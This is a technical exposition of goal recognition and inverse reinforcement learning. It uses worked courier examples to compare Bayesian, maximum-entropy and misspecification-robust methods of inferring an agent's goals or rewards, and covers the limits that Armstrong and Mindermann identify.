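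Finding optimal plans took between 20 and 35 minutes per problem. A planner that returned the best plan it found within a time limit took about four minutes and did equally well once the observer had seen 30% of the actions. A greedy version that stopped at its first plan took under a minute, but it missed the true word 27% of the time even when the observer had seen every action. In a simulated attack on a computer network, however, the greedy version always ranked the attacker's true goal among the most likely. Approximate planning seems to reduce accuracy much more in some domains than in others.

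These tests are less informative about how well the method copes with mistakes, because the simulated agents followed optimal plans in four of the six domains. The formula also considers only the lowest-cost plan of each kind. If a goal has four plans with the same lowest cost and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives the observations a probability of one half, although one quarter would make more sense.

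The method suits an observer who has a short list of goals, a good description of what each action does and an incomplete record of the agent's behaviour. Older systems relied on a library of known plans, and *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) shows how to translate such a library into a planning problem. The method as described needs actions with predictable effects and a starting state that both agent and observer know. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, also by Ramírez and Geffner, extends it to actions with random effects and to agents who see only part of their surroundings.

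### From a list of goals to all reward functions

A list of destinations does not account for a courier who is bound for shop B but dislikes the traffic on the east road. If this courier minds the traffic as much as three extra minutes of driving, going north is equivalent to 7 minutes of driving and going east to 9. The probability of a turn north is then 0.88, the same as for a courier bound for shop A.

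Adding this possibility weakens the inference. Suppose the prior is 50% for shop A, 40% for shop B and 10% for shop B with the dislike of traffic. After a turn north, the posterior for shop A is 69% instead of 77%. But the observer can't list every combination of preferences, because the dislike could be worth one minute or ten, and the courier might also care about hills, tolls or passing a favourite café.

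In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir instead put a prior over all reward functions. They give each state its own reward and assume that an agent's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value, as in the Boltzmann rule. They write beta as alpha and describe it as the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. The method outputs a posterior distribution over reward functions.

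An example shows why a distribution over reward functions is needed. An agent keeps returning to one state, where its usual action leads back to the same state 40% of the time and to each of two others 30% of the time. The agent may value the state it returns to, or it may be using that state to reach one of the others. A method that reported only one reward function would hide this uncertainty.

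Because there are so many reward functions to choose from, the result depends heavily on the prior. If most states probably don't matter to the agent, the observer can use a prior that concentrates each state's reward near zero. If the agent probably has a goal, a prior with one peak at low rewards and another at high rewards fits better. For an adventure game, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of similar states. For instance, whether a door is locked makes little difference to the value of picking up the treasure behind it.

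Computing the posterior directly is too hard, so an algorithm called PolicyWalk samples from it by moving through the space of reward functions in small random steps. At each step it proposes a slightly different reward function. It always accepts the proposal if it is more probable than the current reward function, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the proposal's posterior probability divided by the current one's. Over a long run, the algorithm visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. Since it uses only ratios, it never has to scale the probabilities to add up to 1. A small change in rewards usually leaves the optimal policy almost unchanged, so the algorithm can adjust the previous policy instead of planning from scratch.

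Ramachandran and Amir recommend averaging the samples. They prove that the policy that is optimal for the average reward function loses the least reward in expectation, given the observer's uncertainty. The average is useful for a helper who has to settle on one policy, but it is a worse summary for predicting the agent. If the courier wants to reach either shop A or shop B, the average describes a courier who half wants to reach each, and there may be no such courier. A predictor should keep all the samples and work out what the agent would do under each.

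In simulations with between 10 and 1,000 states, the method recovered the true rewards more accurately than the algorithm from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes optimal behaviour. Neither simulated agent was Boltzmann-rational. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method therefore tolerated some difference between the assumed planner and the real one, but the comparison doesn't show how much difference is safe, because the other algorithm's assumption was also wrong.

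Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning suits an agent that may care about several things at once. Ramachandran and Amir mention poker players, who may like certain hands as well as money. With few observations, the posterior mostly reflects the prior, and even with many, different reward functions can remain equally probable.

### Probabilities for whole routes

The Boltzmann rule as used so far assigns probabilities to one action at a time, so it can give equally good routes different probabilities when they branch. Suppose three equally good routes lead from the depot to a shop. One follows the north road all the way, and the other two share the east road until it forks. At the gate, both roads offer an equally good journey, so the courier takes each half the time. The courier then splits the eastern journeys equally between the two branches, so the north route gets a probability of 50%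 and each east route gets 25%.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) use an example like this to argue for assigning probabilities to whole routes. Their rule makes a route's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so each of the three routes gets one third. They point out that under the action-by-action rule, the best policy may not be the most probable one.

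Neither rule is right for every agent. A driver who compares complete routes before setting off seems closer to the rule of Ziebart and colleagues, and one who decides at each junction seems closer to the original rule. If the two east routes differ only in which side of a small square they pass, most drivers would probably think of them as one route, and counting them separately would wrongly give the east road two thirds of the traffic.

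The rule comes from a principle for choosing among probability distributions. Ziebart and colleagues describe each route by its features, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them:

P(route) ∝ exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)

Each f is the amount of a feature on the route, and each w is the weight the driver gives that feature. Many distributions over routes would reproduce the average amount of each feature in the drivers' recorded journeys. The most spread-out of these has the form above. The maximum-entropy principle selects it because it favours some routes over others only on the basis of their features.

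The algorithm finds the weights by comparing the average features of the recorded routes with those the current weights predict. If the real drivers make fewer left turns than predicted, it increases the penalty on left turns and tries again. When the averages match, the model's routes earn the same average reward as the drivers' routes under the drivers' true weights, whatever those are, as long as only these features matter. The algorithm may still have found different weights. The model has no separate beta, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling beta.

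Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to location data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and the model used 22 features describing road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted |
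|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Boltzmann rule for each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences, and a smaller part came from modeling whole routes instead of individual actions. The maximum-entropy model also gave the drivers' actual routes a higher average log probability than the action-by-action model did (−6.85 against −7.91). This matters for inferring goals because the likelihood of a destination depends on the probability of the observed route, not just on which route is most probable.

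Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning suits an observer who has many recorded journeys and a good idea of which features matter to the agent. It is easiest to justify when actions have predictable results, as they do in road navigation. For actions with random results, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

An observer can also use the learned weights to infer a destination. The observer first learns from completed trips how drivers trade time against turns and types of road, then watches the start of a new trip and calculates how probable that start would be for each possible destination. The courier example assumed that couriers mind a minute on either road equally. With records of earlier deliveries, the observer could estimate how much they mind each road before interpreting a turn north.

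## Ambiguous and distorted results, and how to detect them

Several reward functions may fit an agent's behaviour equally well, even when the observer assumes the right planner and has unlimited observations. If the assumed planner is slightly wrong, the observer may become confident in a reward function that is far from the true one.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a courier can serve either of two customers, and each trip has two legs, with the delivery on the second. On the north road, the first leg costs 2 and the delivery earns 10. On the east road, which runs through a market, the first leg costs 1 and the delivery earns 6. The courier discounts the second leg by a factor γ of 0.9, so going north is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10, or 7, and going east is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6, or 4.4.

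The other rows of this table change the rewards, but north stays the better choice.

| Reward function | Rewards on the north road | Rewards on the east road | Value of north | Value of east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2, then 10 | −1, then 6 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Every reward doubled | −4, then 20 | −2, then 12 | 14.0 | 8.8 |
| 1 added to every reward | −1, then 11 | 0, then 7 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Shaped at the market | −2, then 10 | 26, then −24 | 7.0 | 4.4 |

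A courier who always takes the best road goes north in every row. For a Boltzmann-rational courier with a beta of 1, doubling the rewards raises the probability of going north from 0.93 to more than 0.99. But doubling beta would have the same effect, so an observer who doesn't know beta can't infer the scale of the rewards.

Adding a constant is harmless here because both trips have two legs. But the couriers in earlier examples lose 1 for every minute until they deliver. If the observer added 2 to each minute's reward, a courier would gain 1 a minute and do best by never delivering.

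The last row is an example of potential-based shaping. It gives the courier an extra 27 for reaching the market and takes away 30 on the next leg. The courier discounts the next leg by a factor of 0.9, so losing 30 then is as bad as losing 27 now, and the two changes cancel.

Shaping a reward function means giving each state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any number, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. In the example, Φ is 30 at the market and 0 everywhere else. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition function. But it can change the rewards so much that someone who took the last row literally would conclude that the courier likes reaching the market and dislikes making the delivery.

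Moving reward between lucky and unlucky outcomes also leaves behaviour unchanged, provided the average stays the same. Suppose a road is jammed half the time, and driving along it earns −2 when it is clear and −10 when it is jammed. The courier has to choose a route before finding out, so only the average reward of −6 affects the choice. Rewards of 100 and −112 have the same average and would lead to the same behaviour.

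*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that unlimited observation of a Boltzmann-rational agent in one environment determines its reward function up to shaping and redistribution, if the observer knows beta, the discount factor and the transition function. Neither changes how the reward function ranks policies in that environment, so the ambiguity is harmless there. An optimal agent reveals less because it never takes a worse option. If an optimal courier always goes north, an observer can't tell whether the east road is slightly worse or much worse, which they could infer from how often a Boltzmann-rational courier goes east.

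The ambiguity can do harm when the observer applies the reward function under different conditions. For a courier with a discount factor of 0.8, the original rewards make north worth 6 and east worth 3.8. The shaped rewards leave north at 6 but make east worth 26 − 0.8 × 24, or 6.8. Two reward functions that are indistinguishable at 0.9 therefore make different roads optimal at 0.8. Similarly, if the frequency of jams falls to 40%, the average reward for the unreliable road rises from −6 to −5.2 under one set of rewards and to 15.2 under the other.

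### Choosing an environment that separates two candidates

An observer who can change the agent's surroundings can remove some of this ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes representational unidentifiability, which comes from how the observer writes down a reward function, from experimental unidentifiability, which comes from having seen too little.

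Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets differ only in their zero point and unit. Amin and Singh therefore rescale every reward function so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1. They also assume that the agent doesn't give every state the same reward, since no experiment can rule that out. Because they attach rewards to states rather than to moves between them, their analysis doesn't cover the general case of shaping.

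Their example of experimental unidentifiability is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward that the agent collects whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. Moving the walls can show that y is rewarding too. If the agent then prefers y in a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, that limits how much more x can be worth.

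The same approach works for the first depot. The north road reaches shop A in 3 minutes and shop B in 5, while the east road reaches shop A in 5 minutes and shop B in 3. One candidate is a courier going to shop A, and the other is a courier going to shop B who likes the north road as much as saving three minutes of driving. If they plan perfectly, both turn north every morning.

A delay of 1.5 minutes on the north road would make the two couriers choose different roads. The courier bound for A would still save half a minute by going north, while the courier bound for B would save half a minute by going east. If couriers make mistakes, however, differences this small make the choice of road weak evidence of the destination. With a beta of 1, the courier bound for A would turn north with probability 0.62, and the courier bound for B with probability 0.38.

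A new shortcut from the east road that reaches shop A in one minute would be a better test. A courier bound for A would turn east with probability 0.88, and one bound for B with probability 0.27. If the courier knows about the shortcut, one morning with it provides, on average, about as much evidence as seven or eight mornings with the delay. An observer can choose a test like this before changing anything, by running the planner for both candidates in each possible environment and picking the environment where their predicted actions differ most.

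Amin and Singh show how precisely an observer could infer rewards if it controlled every transition. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. Each round halves the number of states that could be the best, and the observer finds the worst state in a similar way. In every other state, the observer then lets the agent choose between staying there and entering a lottery between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the lottery has a 70% chance of the best state, its current state has a reward of 0.7, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The observer adjusts the odds after each choice and can test all the states at once. With 16 states, it takes four rounds to find the best state, four to find the worst, and seven more to estimate every other reward to within 0.01.

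Few observers have this much control. For an observer limited to certain environments, Amin and Singh propose choosing the one guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, whatever the agent does, and choosing again in the same way after each observation. They prove that this greedy procedure needs more experiments than the best possible strategy by only a logarithmic factor.

Researchers tested repeated experiments on simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Without repeated experiments, even the best combination of maze and selection rule they tried left an error of more than 5 in some square's estimated reward. They report that their choice of further mazes effectively reduced such errors. These agents never made mistakes, so the observer could discard any reward function that conflicted with even one action,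 which would be unsafe with real agents.

### Impatience or preference

Suppose an agent takes a prize worth 10 now instead of one that the observer thinks is worth 15, available two periods later. The agent may be impatient. If its discount factor γ is below about 0.82, the later prize's present value, 15γ², is less than 10. Or the agent may be patient but value the later prize less than the observer thinks. With a γ of 0.9, the choice makes sense if the later prize is worth less than about 12.3 to the agent.

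Offering both prizes at the same time removes the delay and shows which one the agent prefers. Lotteries like Amin and Singh's can then show by how much. Once the observer knows how much the agent values each prize, varying the delay narrows down the discount factor.

Economists encounter this problem when they estimate preferences from a series of choices, such as when to retire from work or when to replace a machine. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that even unlimited data on such choices can't determine the agent's utilities unless the analyst fixes three things: the discount factor, the distribution of unobserved influences on each choice, and the utility of one reference option. The Boltzmann rule corresponds to one assumption about the unobserved influences. Fixing the reference option's utility in every state removes the ambiguity that shaping would otherwise cause. The analyst can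 estimate the discount factor instead of fixing it if some variable affects what happens later but not the current utility of the agent's options. For a machine's owner, a warranty that expires next year might be such a variable.

All this assumes exponential discounting, where each further period of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), often seems to fit people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising in the next period has a reward of −16, and the benefits in the period after that have a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0.

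With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1, so joining and exercising looks better than going home. After the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1, and going home looks better. Skalse and Abate describe three ways an agent might handle this reversal:

- A resolute agent keeps to its original plan, so it joins and exercises.
- A naive agent joins without foreseeing that it will change its mind, and then goes home.
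- A sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins.

All three agents have the same reward and discount functions. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would struggle to explain why the naive agent paid for a membership and didn't use it, and might decide that the agent had made a mistake or that it enjoys buying memberships.

An observer can test for such reversals by offering the same pair of prizes further in advance. An agent with k = 1 prefers 10 now to 15 in two periods, because the 15 is worth 15/3 = 5. If both prizes are delayed by ten more periods, their values are 10/11 and 15/13, so the agent prefers the 15. An exponential discounter with fixed preferences would make the same choice both times, apart from occasional mistakes.

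Even an observer who knows exactly how the agent discounts may be unable to work out what it would do if it discounted exponentially. Skalse and Abate prove this for Boltzmann versions of all three agents, in problems that always end and where the agent has some influence over which state comes next. Suppose the exponential discount factor γ differs from the weight the observed agent gives a reward one period away relative to an immediate one, which is 1/2 for the agent at the gym. Then every reward function has a counterpart that leads to the same behaviour in the observed agent but to different optimal policies under exponential discounting. Someone who wanted to help the naive agent act consistently would therefore need evidence beyond its behaviour, or a prior that favours some of these reward functions over others.

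### When the planner is slightly wrong

The straight-line distance between two lists of rewards is a misleading measure of how much an inferred reward function differs from the true one. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 moves a reward function a long way without changing any preference. A reward function with tiny rewards is very close to its own negative, which reverses every preference.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance that avoids both problems. It belongs to a family known as STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, and they compute it as follows:

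1. Consider all the versions of a reward function that differ only by shaping or redistribution, and take the one with the smallest length (the square root of the sum of its squared rewards).
2. Divide every reward by that length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same with the other reward function, and halve the straight-line distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* links this distance to the harm an error could do. Suppose someone switches to a policy that the inferred reward function ranks higher. The most they can lose, as a share of the true gap between the best and worst policies, is small if and only if the distance is small.

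Some wrong assumptions about the planner do no harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) identify these assumptions for an observer who has unlimited data and finds a reward function that reproduces the agent's policy under the assumed planner. Their results cover the Boltzmann rule, optimal planning and maximum causal entropy. Under maximum causal entropy, which is related to Ziebart and colleagues' rule for whole routes, the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

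| Assumed planner | True planner | What the observer still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Boltzmann with a different beta | The ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann | Any planner that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Which policies are optimal |
| Maximum causal entropy | The same, with a different weight on the bonus | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal | Any other planner | Nothing guaranteed |

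In every row, the observer has the correct discount factor and transition function. The two Boltzmann rows are exact, meaning that no other true planner would guarantee the same result.

An observer who assumes the wrong choice rule can misjudge how an agent ranks the options it rarely takes. Suppose three roads are worth 10, 9 and 0 to a courier, who takes the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule, under which options chosen equally often have equal utility, will correctly identify the best road but conclude that the other two are worth the same. If the best road closes, the observer will give each of the others a 50% chance, although the courier strongly prefers the one worth 9.

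A wrong beta changed the posterior for shop A a great deal in earlier examples, but it seems harmless in the table. The earlier examples used one or two turns and a list of goals with costs fixed in minutes. When data is unlimited and rewards can vary freely, an observer who assumes half the true beta infers rewards twice their true size and still ranks every policy correctly.

A wrong discount factor is more serious. In 2023 Skalse and Abate showed that it could lead the observer to the wrong optimal policies. In 2024 they proved that even a nearly correct factor doesn't guarantee nearly correct results, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023. If the agent's choices have any effect on what happens next, then however small the error in the discount factor, the observer can't be sure of inferring a reward function within a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which is a very large error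 on this scale. The result applies to any planner whose behaviour stays the same under shaping, including all those in the table. They proved the same for arbitrarily small errors in the transition function.

The loan at the market shows how assuming the wrong discount factor can distort the inferred rewards. Suppose the courier's discount factor is 0.8, the original rewards are correct, and the observer assumes a factor of 0.9. The courier plans perfectly and goes north. At 0.9, both the original and the shaped rewards explain this choice, so the observer might infer the shaped ones. But at the courier's actual factor of 0.8, the shaped rewards favour the east road instead.

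These are worst cases, and smaller errors matter only with stranger reward functions. If the courier's discount factor were 0.89, the potential at the market would have to exceed 256 to reverse the ranking, which implies rewards more than 20 times as large as any original reward. A prior that favours small rewards, like those of Ramachandran and Amir, would make such a reward function very improbable. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible reward functions may avoid some of these errors, as long as the set still includes the true one. For example, if a courier is rewarded only for completing one delivery and the roads are predictable, the quickest route is best at any discount factor.

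Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any planner whose policy changes smoothly with the rewards, two policies can be arbitrarily close while the reward functions behind them are almost as far apart as possible. This can happen when agents are nearly indifferent between their options. With a beta of 1, a courier who values the north road 0.04 more than the east road takes it 51% of the time, and a courier with the opposite preference takes it 49% of the time. An observer could easily confuse the two even after watching a few hundred trips. In this case the mistake would do the courier very little harm, and the observer could tell that it was possible because the choice probabilities would be close to even.

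Skalse and Abate conclude that anyone who uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer preferences should do so cautiously and examine the results. Their theorems show that small errors can have large effects, but not how often this happens with real agents and sensible priors.

### Checking the answer

An observer can test an inferred reward function by predicting what the agent will do in environments not used in the inference. It is better to set aside all the courier's mornings when a road was closed or the traffic was unusual than to set aside a random tenth of the mornings, which involve the same roads as the rest. The flexible algorithms that Andrews and colleagues studied would have passed the weaker test on random mornings.

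Suppose the inferred reward function implies that the courier will turn north on 73% of the mornings after a new bridge opens, or about 29 of the first 40. If the courier turns north on only 20, the shortfall is just over three standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance. The reward function, the planner or the observer's map is probably wrong. A successful prediction is less conclusive, because it can't rule out other reward functions that imply the same behavior. The original and shaped rewards at the market would both pass any test in which the courier's discounting stayed the same. If the observer doesn't know the planner at all, even correct predictions in every environment don't determine the agent's preferences.

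A second check is to repeat the inference with other plausible values of beta and the discount factor. In the earlier example of a single turn north, shop A was the more likely destination for every beta above zero, but its probability ranged from 59% to 98%. The observer could therefore rely on the ranking of the two shops but not on the exact probability. For the agent who took 10 now, the discount factor limits how much the later prize can be worth.

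| Assumed discount factor | Most the later prize can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 20.4 |
| 0.80 | 15.6 |
| 0.90 | 12.3 |
| 0.95 | 11.1 |

An observer asking whether the agent values the later prize at 15 would get different answers from different rows. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, so it makes sense to try a wide range of discount rates. If the answer changes within that range, the observer should report the range or look for choices that separate impatience from preference.

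The observer should also check how well the leading candidate goal explains the behaviour, not only whether it does better than the others, because the true goal may not be among the candidates.

Suppose a courier passes six junctions, and at each one the faster road saves two minutes. At five of them, the courier takes the road that is slower for both shop A and shop B. At the sixth, the courier takes the road that is faster for A and slower for B. With a beta of 1 and equal priors, the five bad turns are equally unlikely for both shops, so they don't affect the posterior. The sixth turn alone gives shop A a posterior of 88%. But fewer than one in 7,000 couriers bound for shop A would make at least five such mistakes in six turns. The observer can find this probability by calculating or simulating how couriers with each goal would drive. If it is this low for every candidate goal, the model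 is most likely missing something, such as a third shop or a closed road.

Some goal recognition methods give more confident results when an agent wastes effort. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) identifies this problem in Ramírez and Geffner's formula, which scores each goal by 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ is the extra cost of a plan that includes the observed actions. If the wasted effort raises Δ equally for every goal, all the scores fall, but the leading goal's share of the total rises. This happens because the 1 in the denominator reduces the leading goal's score by the largest proportion, and its effect shrinks as the exponentials grow.

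In Masters and Sardina's alternative, confidence falls when the agent's behaviour fits none of the goals well. For each goal, the observer divides the cost of an optimal plan by the lowest cost of any plan that includes everything the agent has done so far. The largest of these ratios is the rationality measure. It equals 1 if the agent's path is part of an optimal plan for at least one goal. It equals 0.5 if the best-fitting goal could have been reached in 10 minutes but will now take 20, including the time already spent.

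The observer raises this measure to a chosen power and uses the result as beta. With a power of 2, a measure of 0.5 gives a beta of 0.25. A higher power makes confidence fall faster. Each goal's probability is then proportional to its prior multiplied by exp(−βΔ), which leaves out the 1 that caused the problem in the earlier formula.

Masters and Sardina compared the formulas on a grid with three goals. The agent sets off on an optimal path to one of them, then walks in a loop that keeps returning to the same square. The table gives the probability of the leading goal.

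| Visit to the square | Ramírez and Geffner's formula, beta 0.1 | Masters and Sardina's formula, power 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 98% |
| Second | 47% | 58% |
| Third | 48% | 43% |
| Tenth | 48% | 34% |

By the tenth visit, Masters and Sardina's formula makes the three goals almost equally likely. It ranks the goals in the same order as Ramírez and Geffner's formula throughout, so it changes only how confident the observer is.

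When an agent's behaviour becomes more costly for every goal, the gap between two goals' probabilities can grow, although Masters and Sardina claim that it always shrinks. In their own example, the gap between the two trailing goals grows from less than 2 percentage points to about 16 between the first and second visits to the square. If the goals have equal priors and the extra cost is the same for each, the formula brings the ratio of any two probabilities closer to 1 and makes the leading goal less probable. Both effects can fail if the extra cost differs between goals. For example, a courier who wastes a minute at the gate and then drives almost all the way to shop A has raised the total cost of reaching either shop. The observer should now be more confident in shop A, and the formula does make it more probable.

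The rationality measure covers the whole path, so one large detour early in a trip keeps confidence low even if the courier drives sensibly afterwards. It also depends on the list of goals and the assumed costs. A courier who is heading efficiently for an unlisted shop, or trying to mislead the observer, can score as badly as one who is lost. Looking at where the extra cost arose can help separate these explanations. A single large detour suggests an errand or a closed road, while small extra costs at many junctions are more likely to mean that the courier is careless or that the observer has assumed the wrong costs.

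## What behaviour cannot settle when the planner is unknown

Every method so far relies on an assumption about how the agent plans. An observer may not know whether the courier's beta is 0.25 or 1, but assumes it is above zero, which means the courier picks the better road more often than the worse one. Without that assumption, the same action can support the opposite conclusion about the courier's preferences.

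At the second depot, going north saves two minutes for a courier bound for shop A and costs an extra minute for one bound for shop B. With a beta of 1, a turn north gave shop A a posterior of 0.77. With a beta of −1, couriers favour the slower road. A courier bound for A turns north with probability 0.12 and one bound for B with probability 0.73, so the posterior for shop A is 0.14. An observer who considers the two betas equally likely gets a posterior of exactly 0.5, and so learns nothing about the courier's destination from the turn.

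Watching the same gate on more mornings doesn't solve the problem, because a courier bound for A with a beta of 1 and a courier bound for B with a beta of −2 both turn north there 88% of the time. They differ at the fork further on, where the first turns left with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.98. But the fork separates them only because the observer has narrowed the possibilities to two shops and an unknown beta. A courier that wants the parcel to reach shop A as late as possible, but favours the options it likes least, would behave exactly like one that wants it there early and has a beta of 1, at every junction and on every map.

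### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem generalises this example to an observer who knows the agent's complete policy and allows any planner. The proof defines a planner that returns this policy whatever reward function it receives. Paired with any reward function, this planner reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. The behaviour excludes only planners that could never produce this policy.

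Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three pairs of this kind, which they call degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | The courier it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the rewards are | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and drives by rote |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in the policy, 0 for any other | Wants, at each junction, to make exactly the turn it makes |
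| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in the policy, 0 for any other | Dislikes every turn it makes, and makes it anyway |

The anti-greedy pair reverses both the planner and the utility function of the greedy pair. These reversals cancel out, so the two pairs produce the same behaviour. Reversing both parts of any other pair also leaves its behaviour unchanged.

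All three pairs predict the same turns, but each would lead a helper to act differently. A helper who believed in the indifferent courier would see no reason to act, one who believed in the greedy courier would protect its routine, and one who believed in the anti-greedy courier would try to prevent any turn it was about to make. The ambiguity also matters to an observer with an incomplete record, because none of these pairs offers any basis for predicting a turn that isn't already in the policy.

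The same ambiguity arises in advertising. If a shopper buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, they may like the product once they have seen the advert, and have chosen sensibly. Or the advert may have overridden their preferences and left them worse off. Both accounts fit everything the shopper buys, with and without the advert. Watching an agent in new surroundings often reduces the ambiguity when the planner is known, but it may not when the planner is unknown.

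Regret is the usual measure of how much a helper could lose by acting on the wrong reward function. It is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy the helper follows. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a similar problem. They conclude that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

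Take the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and its negative, which makes the best policy the worst. Whatever policy the helper follows, its regrets under the two functions add up to the gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. For instance, suppose either that going north is worth 1 and going east −1, or the reverse. The gap is 2. A helper who always goes north loses 2 if east is the better direction, and one who tosses a coin loses 1 on average in either case.

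This is a worst case. A helper could expect to do much better if it had good reason to think one of the two reward functions unlikely, but that reason would have to come from something other than the agent's behaviour.

### Whether simplicity helps

Perhaps an observer could choose the simplest planner and reward function that fit the policy, just as people draw a straight line through points when it fits, even though infinitely many other curves also fit. To test this idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A common prior based on this measure halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program length.

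A planner and a reward function fit a policy if running the planner on the reward function produces that policy. Given the shortest program for any such pair, a few more instructions can build a planner that outputs the policy whatever its input, and pair it with a reward of zero. If the extra instructions take at most c bits, this indifferent pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs are nearly as short for similar reasons. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward function also adds at most c bits, so a reward function and its negative are about equally simple.

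These results hold for what Armstrong and Mindermann call a reasonable language, one in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could design a language that gave the right pair a one-character name and made every other pair enormously long, and no accepted definition excludes such languages. This loophole seems minor, because the instructions are a loop over the available actions, a comparison and a change of sign, which are short in any ordinary programming language.

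A bigger limitation is that the result shows only that degenerate pairs are nearly the shortest, and a small difference in length can matter a lot. If the right pair were the shortest and the indifferent pair were 20 bits longer, a prior that halves with every bit would make the indifferent pair about a million times less probable than the right pair. So the result doesn't show, on its own, that a preference for simplicity leads to the wrong answer.

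The result about signs is harder to avoid. A program that imitates the punctual courier would probably calculate how many minutes each route takes and pick the smallest number. That courier could dislike travel time and pick the route it likes most, or like travel time and pick the route it likes least. The same program fits both readings, so neither is simpler. The Boltzmann rule is ambiguous in the same way, because nothing in exp(−β × cost) determines whether the minus sign belongs to the courier's preferences or to its planning.

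Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Penalizing programs that take a long time to run wouldn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair seems slower, since checking the reward for each action means running the policy once per action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner able to read the reward function's code can avoid this slowdown. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, because one half of each is trivial, but an observer could still use the indifferent pair for half the states and the greedy pair for the rest.

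### Whether the right pair is the simplest

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity favours the wrong answer also depends on a conjecture, which they argue for informally. They conjecture that the planner and utility function people would consider a reasonable account of someone have a combined description well above the minimum length.

Human biases are intricate. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify the size of this effect in every situation, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. When Slovic and Tversky gave participants a well-known puzzle about lotteries, they disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.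 People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for working out what someone wants from their behaviour.

One can accept all this and still reject the conjecture. If wanting and planning produce a person's behaviour, a reasonable account of that person may be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, even if the account is very complicated. Disagreement about rationality suggests that a reasonable account contains information the policy lacks, but so does every program that generates the policy, including the shortest, because many programs generate the same policy and the policy doesn't determine which one.

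The courier illustrates this reply. A list of the courier's turns for every combination of open and closed roads soon grows very long as roads are added. A program containing a map, a route-finding method and a destination could be far shorter, so the shortest description of the policy almost certainly includes a route planner and a destination. The indifferent pair would have to contain both and add its wrapper, which makes it slightly longer than the account it was meant to replace.

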